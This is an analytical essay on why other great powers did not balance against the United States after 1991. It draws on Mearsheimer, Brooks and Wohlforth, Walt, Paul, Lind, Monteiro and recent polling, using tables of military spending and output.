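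In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), Mearsheimer argued that armies decide wars between great powers and that large bodies of water sharply limit what armies can do, which he called "the stopping power of water". Ships can carry only part of an army at a time, and the troops must land on a defended coast and then receive supplies across the sea. He concluded that no state could dominate the world without clear nuclear superiority, and that the most a great power could normally do was dominate its own region and stop other states from dominating theirs. European and Asian governments therefore had less to fear from the United States than from an equally strong neighbour, and could use American help against one.

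This reasoning is more robust than Levy and Thompson's because it does not depend on American intentions or on an interest in trade. But Kaufman and colleagues found no consistent effect of geography in their historical cases. The Aegean and the Dardanelles hampered Persia's attempt to conquer Greece, while the Romans used the Mediterranean as a major transport route for their empire.

A distant protector can come to dominate the region where it intervenes, as Rome did in Greece. Around 200 BC Pergamum and Rhodes asked Rome for help against Macedon, the stronger power nearby. Rome seemed safe to invite because it lay across the Adriatic and had no provinces in Greece. Roman armies defeated Macedon and at first withdrew, but by 146 BC Rome had abolished the Macedonian kingdom, destroyed Corinth and taken control of the Greek mainland.

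### What base rate follows?

In these studies, how often dominant states meet a coalition depends on the kind of state and on what we count. Qin met an alliance in about one in six of the wars it started. European land powers regularly met coalitions when they approached hegemony, but not when they were merely the strongest. Leading sea powers met few coalitions, and fewer as their lead grew.

The sea powers are the closest match for the United States, but the evidence from them is thinner than five centuries of data suggest. Only a handful of states have ever led the world at sea, and the many years of data on Britain are not independent of one another. Levy and Thompson doubted that the patterns of these five centuries would carry over to other systems. The potential opponents of the Dutch and the British also had strong land powers nearby, such as France under Louis XIV and Napoleon, which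 gave them a pressing reason to side with the sea power. After 1991 no land power came close to dominating Europe or Asia, so that reason was much weaker, yet the American alliances held.

A forecaster in 1991 who knew this history should not have assumed by default that other states would form a coalition against the United States. The naval record suggested that a formal great-power alliance against it was unlikely, and in the ancient cases states often failed to unite even against a neighbour that was conquering them. But neither record gave much reason to expect that rivals would hold back from building weapons.

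## Was the United States too strong to balance?

Great powers seldom formed coalitions against the leading sea power before 1991, but that alone does not explain why they formed none afterwards. One explanation is that the United States was too far ahead. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, Wohlforth (1999) argued that unipolarity was durable and peaceful, contrary to the common view, and that the main threat to it was an American withdrawal from world affairs.

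*World Out of Balance* (Brooks and Wohlforth 2008) makes the argument most fully. Brooks and Wohlforth accept that a state on its way to dominance risks provoking a coalition. But once its lead is large enough, they think, the stronger it becomes, the less likely others are to oppose it. The preponderance threshold is the power gap beyond which balancing becomes too burdensome or hopeless to attempt. They deliberately leave out nuclear weapons, trade and the spread of democracy, and reason as if little but the distribution of power had changed since the eighteenth century. If they are right, the American lead was enough by itself to prevent balancing.

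### Why a larger lead might deter a coalition

Earlier leading states were strong in some kinds of power and weak in others, so a rival could compete where the leader was weak. Brooks and Wohlforth note that Britain, the leading naval and commercial power of the nineteenth century, had only 24 per cent of the six leading powers' output in the early 1870s, the same share as the United States. France and Russia spent more on their armed forces than Britain and had more soldiers. In the early Cold War the United States led in wealth, ships and aircraft, but the Soviet army was better placed to seize territory in Europe and Asia.

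Balancing was much harder after 1991. Wohlforth (2002), in *U.S. Strategy in a Unipolar World*, calculated that the United States accounted for 55 per cent of military spending among the seven strongest states, 80 per cent of their military research and 43 per cent of their output. American forces also controlled the sea, air and space routes that other states would need to fight far from home. Copying these forces would take decades, because advanced weapons depend on skills, laboratories and factories that a country builds slowly.

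A coalition would also have had to make several armed forces work together. NATO managed this during the Cold War because the United States led it and bore much of the cost, and because its opponent was strong mainly on land. An alliance against the United States would have had no obvious leader, and allies of similar strength tend to quarrel over command, strategy and how to split the cost. The stronger the opponent, the more closely allies have to integrate their forces, and the more control each loses over its own policy. That loss is a serious drawback for governments that balance partly to protect their independence.

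Even governments that want a coalition have a reason not to contribute to it, which is known as the collective-action problem. If other states had restrained the United States, every country worried about American power would have benefited, including those that contributed nothing. Each government can therefore hope that others will act, and if too many wait, no coalition forms even though all would prefer one. Washington could make the problem worse by offering better terms to a wavering member, as Qin did when it offered Chu territory to abandon Qi.

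The first state to balance against the United States would have been exposed to retaliation while it waited for partners. The United States could have armed that state's neighbours and restricted its access to American markets and technology. Brooks and Wohlforth wrote in 2002 that no country wanted to face "the focused enmity of the United States".

A state that built up its forces to balance the United States might have made its neighbours hostile. All the plausible challengers were in Europe and Asia, close to one another and an ocean away from the United States. If China had built forces large enough to worry Washington, they would have worried Japan and India much sooner. Such a build-up could have produced a coalition against China before it did much to reduce the American lead.

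China's policy is the best evidence that these risks mattered, because there is evidence of the government's reasons as well as its behaviour. Avery Goldstein, a specialist on Chinese foreign policy cited by Brooks and Wohlforth, found that Chinese leaders concluded in the mid-1990s that unipolarity would last for decades and decided to avoid direct confrontation. They had seen South-East Asian governments grow nervous about China's territorial claims, and the United States strengthen its alliances with Japan and Australia. But this strategy also fits Layne's view that China was only postponing its challenge until it was richer.

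### Who would have had to join?

Military budgets give a rough idea of the coalition needed to balance the United States. The table uses the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimates for 2001, in billions of dollars at 1998 prices, from Dawn's *Top 15 military spenders* (2002). The United States spent $281.4 billion. The coalition starts with states outside the main American alliances, then adds American allies and finally Saudi Arabia, a close partner.

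| State joining | Its spending | Coalition total | Share of American spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 43.9 | 43.9 | 16% |
| China | 27.0 | 70.9 | 25% |
| India | 12.9 | 83.8 | 30% |
| Brazil | 14.1 | 97.9 | 35% |
| France | 40.0 | 137.9 | 49% |
| Germany | 32.4 | 170.3 | 61% |
| Japan | 38.5 | 208.8 | 74% |
| Britain | 37.0 | 245.8 | 87% |
| Italy | 24.7 | 270.5 | 96% |
| Saudi Arabia | 26.6 | 297.1 | 106% |

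Russia, China and India, which commentators in the 1990s sometimes called a "strategic triangle", together spent less than a third as much as the United States. Matching the American budget would have taken all ten of the next largest spenders, though either India or Brazil (but not both) could have stayed out. Without Japan, the other nine would have reached 92 per cent of American spending. If Japan had kept its alliance and fought alongside the United States, the nine would have had 81 per cent of the two allies' combined spending.

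The coalition would have been less fragile under the State Department's much higher estimate for China, which the Congressional Research Service lists. The ten could have lost any one member except China, but not both Japan and Britain.

These comparisons make the United States look harder to match than it was, because military budgets partly reflect decisions not to balance. Japan and Germany chose to spend little on defence. The same problem affects one of Brooks and Wohlforth's main statistics, that the American share of military spending by the major powers rose from 47 per cent in 1991 to 66 per cent in 2006. The share rose partly because other governments were not arming, but the size of the gap is supposed to explain why they were not.

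Economic output is a better measure of what the others could have done. Japan, Germany, Britain, France, China and Russia together produced about 17 per cent more than the United States in 1999. They would still have produced more without any one of Britain, France, China or Russia, but not without Japan or Germany. All six could have matched the American military budget by spending about 2.6 per cent of their output on defence. The institute's figures imply that they were spending roughly 2 per cent.

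That would have been a light burden, but the United States could have raised its own spending in response. It was spending 3 per cent of its output on defence, and Brooks and Wohlforth put its Cold War average at 7.5 per cent. At that rate its 1999 defence budget would have been nearly $690 billion, well above the roughly $500 billion that the rest of the world spent in 2001. The six would then have needed to spend over 6 per cent of their output to match that, and they would still have lacked the ships, aircraft and bases that the United States had accumulated over decades.

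### The choice facing one government

A simple inequality can illustrate how these obstacles work together, although Brooks and Wohlforth do not use one. A government should join a coalition only if

p × B > C + S

where p is the chance that its own decision tips the outcome, B is what it would gain from a restored balance, C is the cost of arming and of lost independence, and S is the punishment it expects from the United States.

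Suppose ten states must all join for the coalition to succeed, which is close to the situation in the table. One state's decision then matters only if the other nine also join. If it thinks each of them is 90 per cent likely to join, independently of the rest, p is about 39 per cent (0.9^9). With B set at 100 and C and S together at 20, joining is worthwhile because pB is 39, which is more than 20. If it thinks each is only 70 per cent likely to join, p falls to 4 per cent (0.7^9), pB falls to 4, and the state should stay out.

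A smaller American lead would change the answer. If three states had been enough, a government with the same 70 per cent confidence in each of its two partners would have had a 49 per cent chance of deciding the outcome (0.7^2), and it should have joined. A wider gap makes balancing less attractive, even if governments fear the leading state just as much, because more partners have to keep their word. The wider gap also raises C and probably S. Recruiting extra members as insurance helps less than one might expect, because a state has a reason to leave the work to others if the coalition can succeed without it.

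The inequality also shows why the absence of balancing is weak evidence that the United States was too strong to balance. A government will stay out of a balancing coalition if the burden is too great, but also if it expects to gain little from joining. Britain in 2001 did not want American power to be weaker, so we learn nothing about the size of the threshold from its decision not to join a coalition.

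### Where is the threshold?

The argument would be easier to test if someone had specified in advance how large a power gap prevents balancing, but nobody has given a number. Wohlforth's 2002 chapter defines the threshold for unipolarity as the concentration of power that makes a counterbalance prohibitively costly. The claim that balancing is prohibitively costly under unipolarity is then true by definition, and the absence of a coalition cannot confirm it.

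Ikenberry and colleagues consider the threshold passed when only one state clearly meets their standard for a great power, as the United States did in the 1990s. This test does not depend on how other states behave, but it shows only that there was one great power, not whether the burden of matching it would have outweighed the benefits.

Napoleon's France is the nearest thing to an independent benchmark. By 1811, Wohlforth points out, five coalitions against France had failed, Austria and Prussia were its satellites, and Russia was working with it against Britain, partly because Britain opposed Russia's designs on the Ottoman Empire. He thinks France had crossed the threshold for a few years, even though it had a much smaller share of the great powers' resources than the United States had after 1991. A state with a bigger lead should therefore be safer, especially if it is across an ocean.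 He adds that the threshold varies with the number and location of states, which is reasonable but makes his claim harder to test.

The example is less reassuring for the leading state than Wohlforth suggests. Britain never stopped opposing France, and by 1813 Austria and Prussia had joined the coalition that defeated it. Brooks and Wohlforth wrote in 2002 that no group of subordinate powers had ever joined together to topple a hegemon that had already emerged. If France was past the threshold in 1811, the coalition's victory was such a case. Napoleon's losses in Russia made that victory possible by revealing that France was weaker than other governments had thought. A lead that deters opposition may therefore stop deterring it after a disastrous war.

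### What weaker great powers have managed

Lind (2024), in *Back to Bipolarity*, measured how strong past great powers were compared with the strongest state of their time. She started from a standard list of the states that historians and political scientists regard as great powers between 1820 and 1990, rather than from a definition of power. She identified Britain as the leading state in the nineteenth century and the United States in the twentieth. For each decade with adequate data, she divided each great power's output, military spending and other capabilities by the leader's, which produced 76 economic comparisons and 92 military ones.

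She also checked whether each measure separated the great powers from other states. Total output and military spending did so fairly well, but output per person did not, since many small countries are rich and some great powers have been poor. A national average can also hide the industries that matter most in a war. Japan before the Second World War had a low income per person compared with the United States, yet it built advanced ships and aircraft and fought across the Pacific.

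Among Lind's cases, the typical great power had 27 per cent of the leader's output, and the middle half ranged from 17 to 45 per cent. The Soviet Union reached only about 44 per cent of American output at its peak. Lind concludes that a state can wage a dangerous competition against the leader without coming close to its strength. She uses the same thresholds to argue that China has now made the world bipolar.

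The next table compares Lind's historical figures with the position of the six major powers around 2000. The more recent output figures use market exchange rates, whereas Lind adjusts for price differences. Her method would lower Japan's figure and raise China's considerably.

| | Output as share of leader's | Military spending as share of leader's |
|---|---|---|
| Median great power, 1820–1990 | 27% | 48% |
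| Middle half of great powers | 17–45% | 23–105% |
| Japan | 47% | 14% |
| Germany | 23% | 12% |
| Britain | 16% | 13% |
| France | 16% | 14% |
| China | 11% | 10% |
| Russia | 4% | 16% |

None of the six spent enough on its armed forces to fall within the normal range for a great power, which supports the claim that the system was unipolar. But by historical standards, Japan had more than enough output to compete, and Germany was close to the median. Both were weak in military spending, which they could have raised. Japan could have doubled its defence budget and still carried a lighter burden than the United States. Kupchan, writing in the same volume as Wohlforth, similarly objected that polarity depends on both how many resources states have and what they choose to do with them.

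In 2002, Brooks and Wohlforth cited a forecast by Chinese intelligence analysts to show how far behind China was. The analysts expected China to have between slightly more than a third and slightly more than half of American capabilities by 2020. Lind finds that states with an even smaller fraction of the leader's output have often been formidable rivals, though Lind used a different index from the analysts.

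Historians call a state a great power partly because it competed with the strongest states, so Lind's sample of great powers leaves out governments that decided their chances were too poor to try. It shows that states with a quarter of the leader's output have been able to compete, but not that competing was usually worth the cost. To compete, the Soviet Union spent heavily on its military, 12 to 14 per cent of output according to Lind and up to a third according to estimates cited by Brooks and Wohlforth.

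### The preponderance side's best reply

Brooks and Wohlforth had already argued in their 2008 book that weaker states could challenge earlier leaders because they did not have to match them in everything. After a few years of better finances, eighteenth-century France could rebuild a fleet capable of threatening the British navy, and it challenged the British Empire in three separate periods between 1754 and 1801. Russia could not defeat Britain at sea, but it could expand overland through Asia until it was close enough to encourage revolt in India. Germany overtook Britain in industry before it built its battle fleet. The Soviet Union was much poorer than the United States but had comparable military strength.

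On this view, 27 per cent of the leader's output was enough to balance against it only because the leader had a particular weakness. The United States after 1991 had no comparable weakness, and most of the states that might have helped a challenger were its allies. This is a good argument against reading a balancing threshold directly from Lind's figures. The Soviet experience was also a poor guide for Japan or China, because the Soviet Union already had a huge army in the middle of Europe in 1945 and did not have to build one while an established superpower watched.

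Brooks and Wohlforth infer from the British and Soviet cases that Russia and China would have balanced against the United States after 1991 if they could have afforded it. Neither Britain at its height nor the United States in the later Cold War seriously threatened to conquer its main rivals, yet those rivals armed against them. But Brooks and Wohlforth also say that Soviet leaders were pursuing ideological goals and equal status with the United States, and that German leaders before 1914 wanted status and independence from Britain. Some of these motives may have survived in Russia and China, but Japan and Germany showed little sign of them after 1991. The cases therefore do not show that cost held Japan and Germany back.

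The reply is also weaker close to a rival's coast. Brooks and Wohlforth accept that other powers could contest American forces near their homelands, but they do not count China's military build-up as counterbalancing because it did not threaten American military dominance worldwide. That standard is demanding, because China's weapons for keeping the American navy at a distance were an attempt to check a stronger power, even though they did not require global reach like America's. When China began acquiring them in the late 1990s, its military budget was less than a tenth of the American one, by the Stockholm institute's estimates. The American lead may have ruled out a rival worldwide coalition, but it was not large enough to deter this more limited kind of balancing.

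## Did other states hold back because they did not feel threatened?

Japan's economy was more than four times the size of China's in 1999, yet China was the one acquiring weapons to keep the American navy at a distance. If the size of the American lead had been the main thing stopping other states from balancing, Japan should have found it easier to balance than China did. The contrast makes more sense if states respond to danger as well as to strength. In the 1980s, the American political scientist Stephen Walt built this idea into balance-of-threat theory, which holds that states balance against the most threatening state, even if it is not the most powerful.

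### What makes a state threatening

Walt applied the theory to the United States in a chapter of *America Unrivaled*, edited by Ikenberry (2002). He divides a threat into four components:

- total power, meaning resources such as population, wealth and armed forces
- proximity, because armed forces are harder to use the farther they have to travel
- offensive capability, meaning specific means of attacking or destabilising others, such as mobile long-range forces or an ideology that might spread
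- perceived intentions, meaning how aggressive other governments believe the state to be.

If one component rises and the others stay the same, other states become more likely to balance. Waltz's theory uses only the first component, and the two theories led to different predictions for 1945. The United States then had nearly half of the world's output and the only atomic bombs. Most of the other major powers still sided with it against the Soviet Union, which was weaker but had a huge army in the middle of Europe and seemed more aggressive.

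Walt concedes that nobody has found a valid way to add the components of threat together. In the 1930s the states of central and eastern Europe feared one another and the Soviet Union as well as Germany, and did little to balance against Hitler. The theory gives a clear prediction only when one state is plainly more dangerous than the rest.

He also partly accepts Wohlforth's argument that a very large lead discourages opposition, but adds that fear of American punishment deters a government only if it expects to escape punishment by staying quiet. In the earlier inequality, p × B > C + S, the punishment S no longer counts against joining a coalition if the state will suffer it anyway. A government that already faces American hostility therefore has less to lose by looking for partners.

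### The view from five capitals

Walt assessed the threat from the United States once, for the major powers as a group. He thought its capabilities made them wary but none expected it to conquer them. In his view it posed no significant threat to the vital interests of most of them, though China, and perhaps Russia, might be a partial exception. The table applies his components of threat to five governments separately. It leaves out total US power, which was the same for all five and so cannot explain why they reacted differently.

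| | Proximity in the 1990s | Offensive capability | Perceived intentions | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | An ocean away; hosts American troops | Forces there to defend it | Benign | Keep the alliance |
| Japan | An ocean away; hosts American troops | Forces there to defend it | Mostly benign, despite trade disputes | Keep the alliance, especially if China or North Korea arms |
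| Russia | Distant, but NATO is moving closer | Air power; planned missile defences | Suspect, more so after the Kosovo war of 1999 | Balance as far as money allows |
| China | Distant, but American bases are nearby | Carriers and air power; planned missile defences | Suspect, above all over Taiwan | Balance near its own coast |
| Iraq | American troops next door and aircraft overhead | Used against it in 1991 and 1998 | Hostile | Resist by any available means |

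Germany, Japan and China behaved much as the theory predicts. Iraq resisted but found no major power willing to ally with it, and Walt observes that America's open enemies in those years were poor and isolated. Russia fits the theory less well. It had more reason for alarm at the end of the 1990s than at the beginning, but it had cut its military spending sharply because its economy had collapsed. A government can feel threatened but be unable to pay for a response, so cost is still part of the explanation.

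Anyone who fills in such a table today already knows what each government later did, and can easily adjust the column on intentions to fit. Proximity is harder to adjust, and it also explains why Germany and Japan could welcome American forces, since their other potential enemies were much closer.

### Why American intentions seemed tolerable

John Ikenberry, who edited the volume, argued that the United States had made itself less frightening by accepting limits on its power. After 1945 its weaker partners feared that it would dominate or abandon them. The United States joined institutions, especially NATO, that made it harder to do either. Its open political system also gave foreign governments many ways to learn what Washington was planning and lobby against it. In return, the partners accepted American leadership. Ikenberry called this strategic restraint. By the late 1990s he thought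 the arrangement resembled a constitution and would survive without a common enemy.

Waltz thought this reversed cause and effect. In his chapter of Ikenberry's volume, he wrote that strong states use institutions, like laws, in ways that suit them. The United States helped create the Bretton Woods monetary system but broke with it in 1971, when it no longer served American interests. Walt doubted that institutions could hold an alliance together once its members wanted different things. By 2001 the United States had rejected agreements on climate change and an international criminal court, and it chose not to fight in Afghanistan through NATO. An American official explained that relying on fewer people meant needing fewer permissions.

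Ikenberry later made American restraint sound more like a choice. In *Strategic Reactions to American Preeminence* (2003), a paper for the National Intelligence Council, which advises the American government, he predicted that other states would cooperate if Washington worked through agreed rules and resist if it acted alone. He still did not expect a hostile alliance, partly because it would not address their objections. If France objected to how Washington decided to use force, for example, signing a military pact with Russia would not change those decisions. He also thought that the United States, Western Europe and Japan formed a "security community", a group of countries for which war with one another is unthinkable.

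The political scientist John Owen put more weight on shared liberal politics, arguing that liberal states such as France and Germany did not regard the growing power of another liberal state as a threat. His argument fits the difference between Germany and China, but not the case of Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy that accepted American troops on its territory. Paul (2005), in *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy*, adds that liberal states have built empires and have sided with illiberal states against liberal ones. In the 1970s, for example, the United States worked with China and Pakistan against India and the Soviet Union.

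Allies may have held back because they feared American withdrawal more than American domination. Walt sees some truth in this, but points out that if European governments had expected the Americans to leave, they should have built up their own forces much more energetically than they did in the 1990s.

### Is fear of conquest necessary?

Paul argues that the second-tier major powers (he lists China, Russia, France, Britain, Germany, India and Japan) held back because they did not fear for their existence as sovereign states. He treats this fear as a necessary condition of hard balancing. His explanation does not require anyone to think well of the United States. He rejects the label "benign" and describes American policy as quasi-imperial, because Washington installed or propped up friendly governments in regions that mattered to it.

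He gives three reasons why they felt safe from conquest. Some had nuclear weapons. The United States had given no material support to separatists in China, India or Russia. And every major power had learned from the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan that nationalist resistance makes a permanent occupation unworkable. The United States also had little use for foreign land, since it could grow rich through trade and reach distant targets from aircraft carriers and allied bases. The Habsburgs, Napoleon and Hitler, by contrast, had threatened the existence of other great powers.

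A single case of hard balancing without fear of conquest would refute the claim that such fear is necessary. Germany began building its battle fleet in 1898 without expecting Britain to conquer it, and Chinese leaders in the late 1990s hardly expected the United States to occupy Beijing. Paul could answer that China regards Taiwan as its own territory, so American protection of the island affects Chinese sovereignty. But if a dispute over one island counts as a threat to a state's existence, many states will meet the condition, and it no longer explains why balancing was so rare. Fear of conquest probably makes hard balancing much more likely without being necessary for it.

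### Lieber and Alexander's search for balancing

After the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, many commentators predicted a global backlash. In *Waiting for Balancing*, Lieber and Alexander (2005) found little credible evidence that major powers were balancing against the United States in either the hard or the soft sense. They thought that soft balancing was hard to define, that it looked the same as ordinary diplomatic friction, and that the theory's specific predictions had failed. The dispute over Iraq was the main example supporting the opposing view.

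Lieber and Alexander argued that states did not engage in hard balancing because they had no motive to. American strategy after the September 2001 attacks threatened only a few regimes and terrorist groups. Most governments either shared Washington's aims in the war on terrorism or had no direct stake in it. Lieber and Alexander therefore expected balancing only from the states and groups the United States was targeting.

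The military budgets of American allies support the view that those states did not feel threatened. Paul puts the American share of world military spending in 2004–05 at more than 47 per cent, and he saw no significant increase in response from France or Germany. He also saw none from China, but that is harder to accept because China was building forces to use against the American navy. China was not a target of the war on terrorism, so that war cannot explain why it was buying them.

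Their argument does have the advantage that we can identify Washington's targets without first checking who balanced. President George W. Bush named Iraq, Iran and North Korea as an "axis of evil" in January 2002, and North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006. However, North Korea's nuclear programme began decades before the speech, so the test supports their argument only modestly.

### How do we know what governments feared?

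Waltz objected to all such explanations. He argued that unbalanced power is a potential danger "whoever wields it", because intentions can change. He also thought American policy was erratic because the United States had no rival. By his account, the United States did little about the war in Bosnia until Senator Robert Dole moved to make it an election issue, and then acted to preserve its leadership in Europe rather than to protect its own security. He saw little evidence of self-restraint in a century of American intervention in Central America, where no other power could stop the United States.

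Walt can reply that an election does not change how far the United States is from Europe. But Waltz's point is still a serious problem for any explanation that depends on intentions, because a government can change within a year, long before a state could rebuild its army.

Explanations based on threat can also become circular. If our only evidence that Germans felt safe is that Germany did not arm, we explain nothing by saying that it did not arm because Germans felt safe. We need evidence of perceptions that is independent of the behaviour we are trying to explain. The size of military budgets therefore doesn't qualify, although the kinds of weapons a government buys can show which enemy it has in mind.

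Official documents are more useful. Paul takes Russia's military doctrine of 2000 and China's defence policy paper of 2002 as evidence that neither country was preparing for a major war with the United States, though he admits that neither document is explicit about this. But Walt cites research showing that Chinese officers regarded American "hegemonism and power politics" as the main security problem in the world. Both can be right if the officers worried about American interference, particularly over Taiwan, but did not expect an invasion. European leaders complained too, and the German chancellor Gerhard Schröder called the danger of American unilateralism "undeniable". Governments write such documents and speeches partly for effect, so these are better evidence of what a government objected to than of how afraid it was.

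Opinion polls are independent of government policy, but they measure what the public thinks, and the longest series, from the Pew Research Center, starts only in 2002. Wike, Silver and colleagues (2026), in *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally*, report that in surveys between 2002 and 2007, 27 to 53 per cent of Germans said that the United States considered the interests of countries like theirs. Many Germans therefore thought that the United States ignored their country's interests, yet Germany still let its defence spending gradually fall as a share of national income. Resentment of a powerful state is evidently not enough to make a country balance against it.

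### The change in 2025 and 2026

Since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, perceptions of US intentions have changed much faster than the other components of threat. The country's distance from Europe is the same, and its share of world power has changed little. But Trump has questioned the American commitment to NATO, imposed tariffs on allies, threatened to annex Greenland and Canada, and gone to war with Iran alongside Israel. If perceptions of threat only reflected power, they should have stayed about the same.

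A lack of perceived threat does not explain why other states held back. The first two columns of the table give the share of people who called the United States a reliable partner in Pew surveys. The Canadian figures come from Wike and colleagues, the Japanese ones from Axios' *Trump's America gets global side-eye* (2026), and the rest from the Morning Star (2026), a British newspaper. The last two columns come from *People in Many Countries Consider the U.S. an Important Ally* (Fetterolf, Clancy and Lippert, 2025), which reports a Pew survey that asked people to name their country's most important ally and greatest threat without giving them a list.

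| | Reliable partner, 2022 | Reliable partner, 2026 | Most important ally, 2025 | Greatest threat, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 83% | 35% | 55% | 59% |
| Germany | 83% | 39% | 20% | 19% |
| Britain | 82% | 49% | 51% | 18% |
| France | 62% | 27% | 14% | 16% |
| Japan | 76% | 59% | 78% | 18% |

The comparison with 2022 somewhat exaggerates the fall, because Pew asked the earlier question in the months around Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when American help was especially welcome. But the share of Germans who said Washington considers other countries' interests also fell, from 60 per cent in 2023 to 23 per cent in 2026, below every reading from the Iraq War years.

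Doubts about American reliability give Germany a reason to arm against Russia, whereas fear of American aggression would give it a reason to arm against the United States. Only aggression would be a threat from the United States in Walt's sense, and fear of it was uncommon among the larger allies in 2025. Fetterolf and colleagues found that 59 per cent of Germans named Russia as the greatest threat and about half of Japanese named China. The share of Japanese who called the United States their most important ally had risen from 63 per cent in 2019 (Axios, *Where the U.S. ranks as a top ally*, 2019).

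In Canada, by contrast, the share of people naming the United States as the greatest threat rose from 20 per cent in 2019 to 59 per cent in 2025, and a quarter of Canadians named it as both the greatest threat and the most important ally. In Mexico, the share naming it as the greatest threat rose from 56 to 68 per cent. Fetterolf and colleagues note that proximity and past conflict both seem to shape such answers, as Walt would expect. In Canada's case, though, we cannot separate the effect of proximity from that of American intentions, because Canada borders the United States and Trump has talked of annexing it.

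European opinion of the United States seems to have hardened in 2026. The News (2026) reported a Politico poll, taken that March in Poland, Spain, Belgium, France, Germany and Italy, in which 36 per cent saw the United States as a threat and 12 per cent as a close ally. The 36 per cent figure is not comparable with Pew's, because people could call the United States a threat without ranking it first. When YouGov (2026) asked in June and July which country was the greatest threat to world peace, Canadians and Australians named the United States most often, at 37 and 30 per cent. Poles, Germans, Britons and the French still named Russia most often.

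Public evidence about what governments think is more limited, but it points in the same direction. In December 2025 Denmark's military intelligence service wrote in its annual assessment that the United States no longer ruled out using military force, even against allies. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, finds that European elites increasingly contrast their values with those of the Trump administration, as well as with those of Russia and China. A speaker at a discussion held by the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, described uncertainty over a narrative of "good allies and the bad allies", in which NATO's promise of mutual defence might cover only the good ones. The speaker said that nobody knows what makes an ally bad.

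These changes count against the stronger version of Ikenberry's argument. NATO still exists, and the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, in *Transatlantic Publics Lose Confidence That Allies Will Help in Event of Attack*, cites Pew surveys in 13 countries in which a median of 65 per cent viewed the alliance favourably. Allies stopped trusting American power even though the institutions that were supposed to make it predictable were all in place. In 2002 Ikenberry himself asked whether American restraint was rooted in the country's political system or depended on the officials in charge. Events in 2025 and 2026 suggest that it depended heavily on the officials.

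Waltz was right that a dominant state's present intentions do not reliably predict its future ones, and some allied publics now seem to agree. YouGov found that Britons, Canadians and Germans were the most likely to think that Trump had changed American foreign policy permanently. But majorities of 52 to 72 per cent in the six allied countries still wanted good relations with the United States.

Paul's condition now applies to some extent to Canada and Denmark, because an American president has claimed territory that belongs to them. Neither is a major power, and Walt expects weak states to give way to a strong neighbour more often than they oppose it. The larger European states are better able to resist, but Russia is closer to them and more dangerous. A government that distrusts the United States but fears Russia more has good reason to build up its forces while staying in NATO. Its defence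 budget would also rise if it were arming against the United States, so higher spending alone would not show which it was doing.

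## Did nuclear weapons make balancing unnecessary?

Paul listed nuclear weapons as one of three reasons the major powers did not fear conquest by the United States. Other scholars think these weapons explain much more. A state with a reliable nuclear deterrent is safe from invasion, so it may not need to match a stronger state's forces or find allies against it. If that is right, Russia and China could have chosen not to balance against the United States after 1991 even if they distrusted it and could afford to compete with it.

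### How a deterrent can replace an alliance

The argument depends on second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. Before 1945, a state could usually stop an invader only by holding off its army, so a weaker state had to arm or find allies. A state with second-strike capability can destroy an invader's cities even if it is losing on the battlefield. The damage depends on how many of its warheads survive and reach their targets, and hardly at all on how its tanks, ships and aircraft compare with the enemy's.

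If other governments understand this, they will not try to conquer such a state. Its survival then no longer depends on the balance of non-nuclear forces, and it can tolerate a power gap that would once have led it to form an alliance. In the earlier inequality, p × B > C + S, a deterrent lowers B, because restoring the balance would add little to the state's safety. The deterrent also makes challenging the leading state more dangerous, since any war between them might become nuclear.

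### Monteiro's conditions

Monteiro developed this argument most fully in his 2014 book, and defended it against three reviewers in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 3* (Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues, 2015). He does not claim that nuclear weapons always prevent balancing. They make it possible for unipolarity to last, but he expects it to last only if the unipole meets two conditions:

- It accommodates the economic growth of other nuclear-armed states, and does not try to disrupt their trade, investment or supplies of raw materials.
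- It upholds the military status quo in their regions, neither extending its dominance there nor withdrawing.

If the unipole breaks either condition, Monteiro expects the affected states to build conventional forces beyond what they need for deterrence. He considers wealth necessary for a state's long-term survival, so he sees holding back a rival's economy as a threat to that rival's survival even if nobody invades. Withdrawal would leave the states in a region competing with one another, and their arms build-ups would eventually erode the unipole's lead. Under his recommended strategy, "defensive accommodation", the United States might have to let another country's economy overtake its own, and it would often fight weaker states that had no nuclear weapons.

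Layne, one of the reviewers, thought the argument contradicted itself. If fear of nuclear war stops a state from challenging an accommodating unipole, the same fear should stop it from challenging a hostile one. Economic containment works slowly and may fail, so the target would do better to wait than to risk a war. Monteiro replied that a government accepts more risk when its survival is in danger, and that waiting would only leave it weaker. This answers the charge of contradiction, but in making the argument he also concedes that a deterrent alone does not make a state feel secure. The unipole's behavior still matters, which brings his theory closer to Walt's.

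Craig and Amadae (2021), in *The myth of the nuclear revolution*, argue that the United States could not turn its enormous lead into real dominance over Russia and China because their second-strike forces made it too dangerous to invade either country or even to coerce it seriously. They also quote Daniel Deudney, who compared a full-scale nuclear war to several historical catastrophes, such as the fall of Rome and the Black Death, compressed "perhaps into a single afternoon". Speed matters as well as scale. The coalitions against Napoleon took two decades to win, whereas a nuclear-armed state can retaliate within hours and without any partner's consent.

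Ikenberry wrote in 2011 that "deterrence replaces alliance counterbalancing". He also argued that past international orders often ended in great wars, so if nuclear weapons rule out such wars, they shield the American-led order from Russia and China as well as protecting those two states from the United States.

### Which states does the argument cover?

Monteiro sorts states other than the unipole by whether they could plausibly avoid defeat in an all-out defensive war against it. In practice, he uses whether they have nuclear weapons as the test. This puts North Korea in the same category as China, and Japan in the same category as the tiny island state of Nauru. Monteiro accepts that these results look odd, but the distinction gives different predictions for the two categories.

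| | Own deterrent after 1991 | What the argument predicts | What the state did |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Yes | No need to balance | Stayed an American ally |
| Russia | Yes, with thousands of warheads | No conventional arms race, but resistance if American power moves closer | Cut its conventional forces and opposed NATO's enlargement |
| China | Yes, but small and perhaps vulnerable | No attempt to match American global reach while its economy can grow | Built forces for use in its own region |
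| Germany | No | Needs a protector or its own deterrent | Kept American protection |
| Japan | No | Needs a protector or its own deterrent | Kept American protection |
| Iran | No | Wants a deterrent because it has no protector | Built up its capacity to enrich uranium |

France is weak evidence, because it had no reason to fear an American invasion even without nuclear weapons. Russia is more informative. Mearsheimer took Russia's opposition to NATO enlargement as a sign that Moscow did not think its nuclear forces made it completely secure. Monteiro answers that his theory predicts this opposition, since the United States was changing the status quo in Russia's region.

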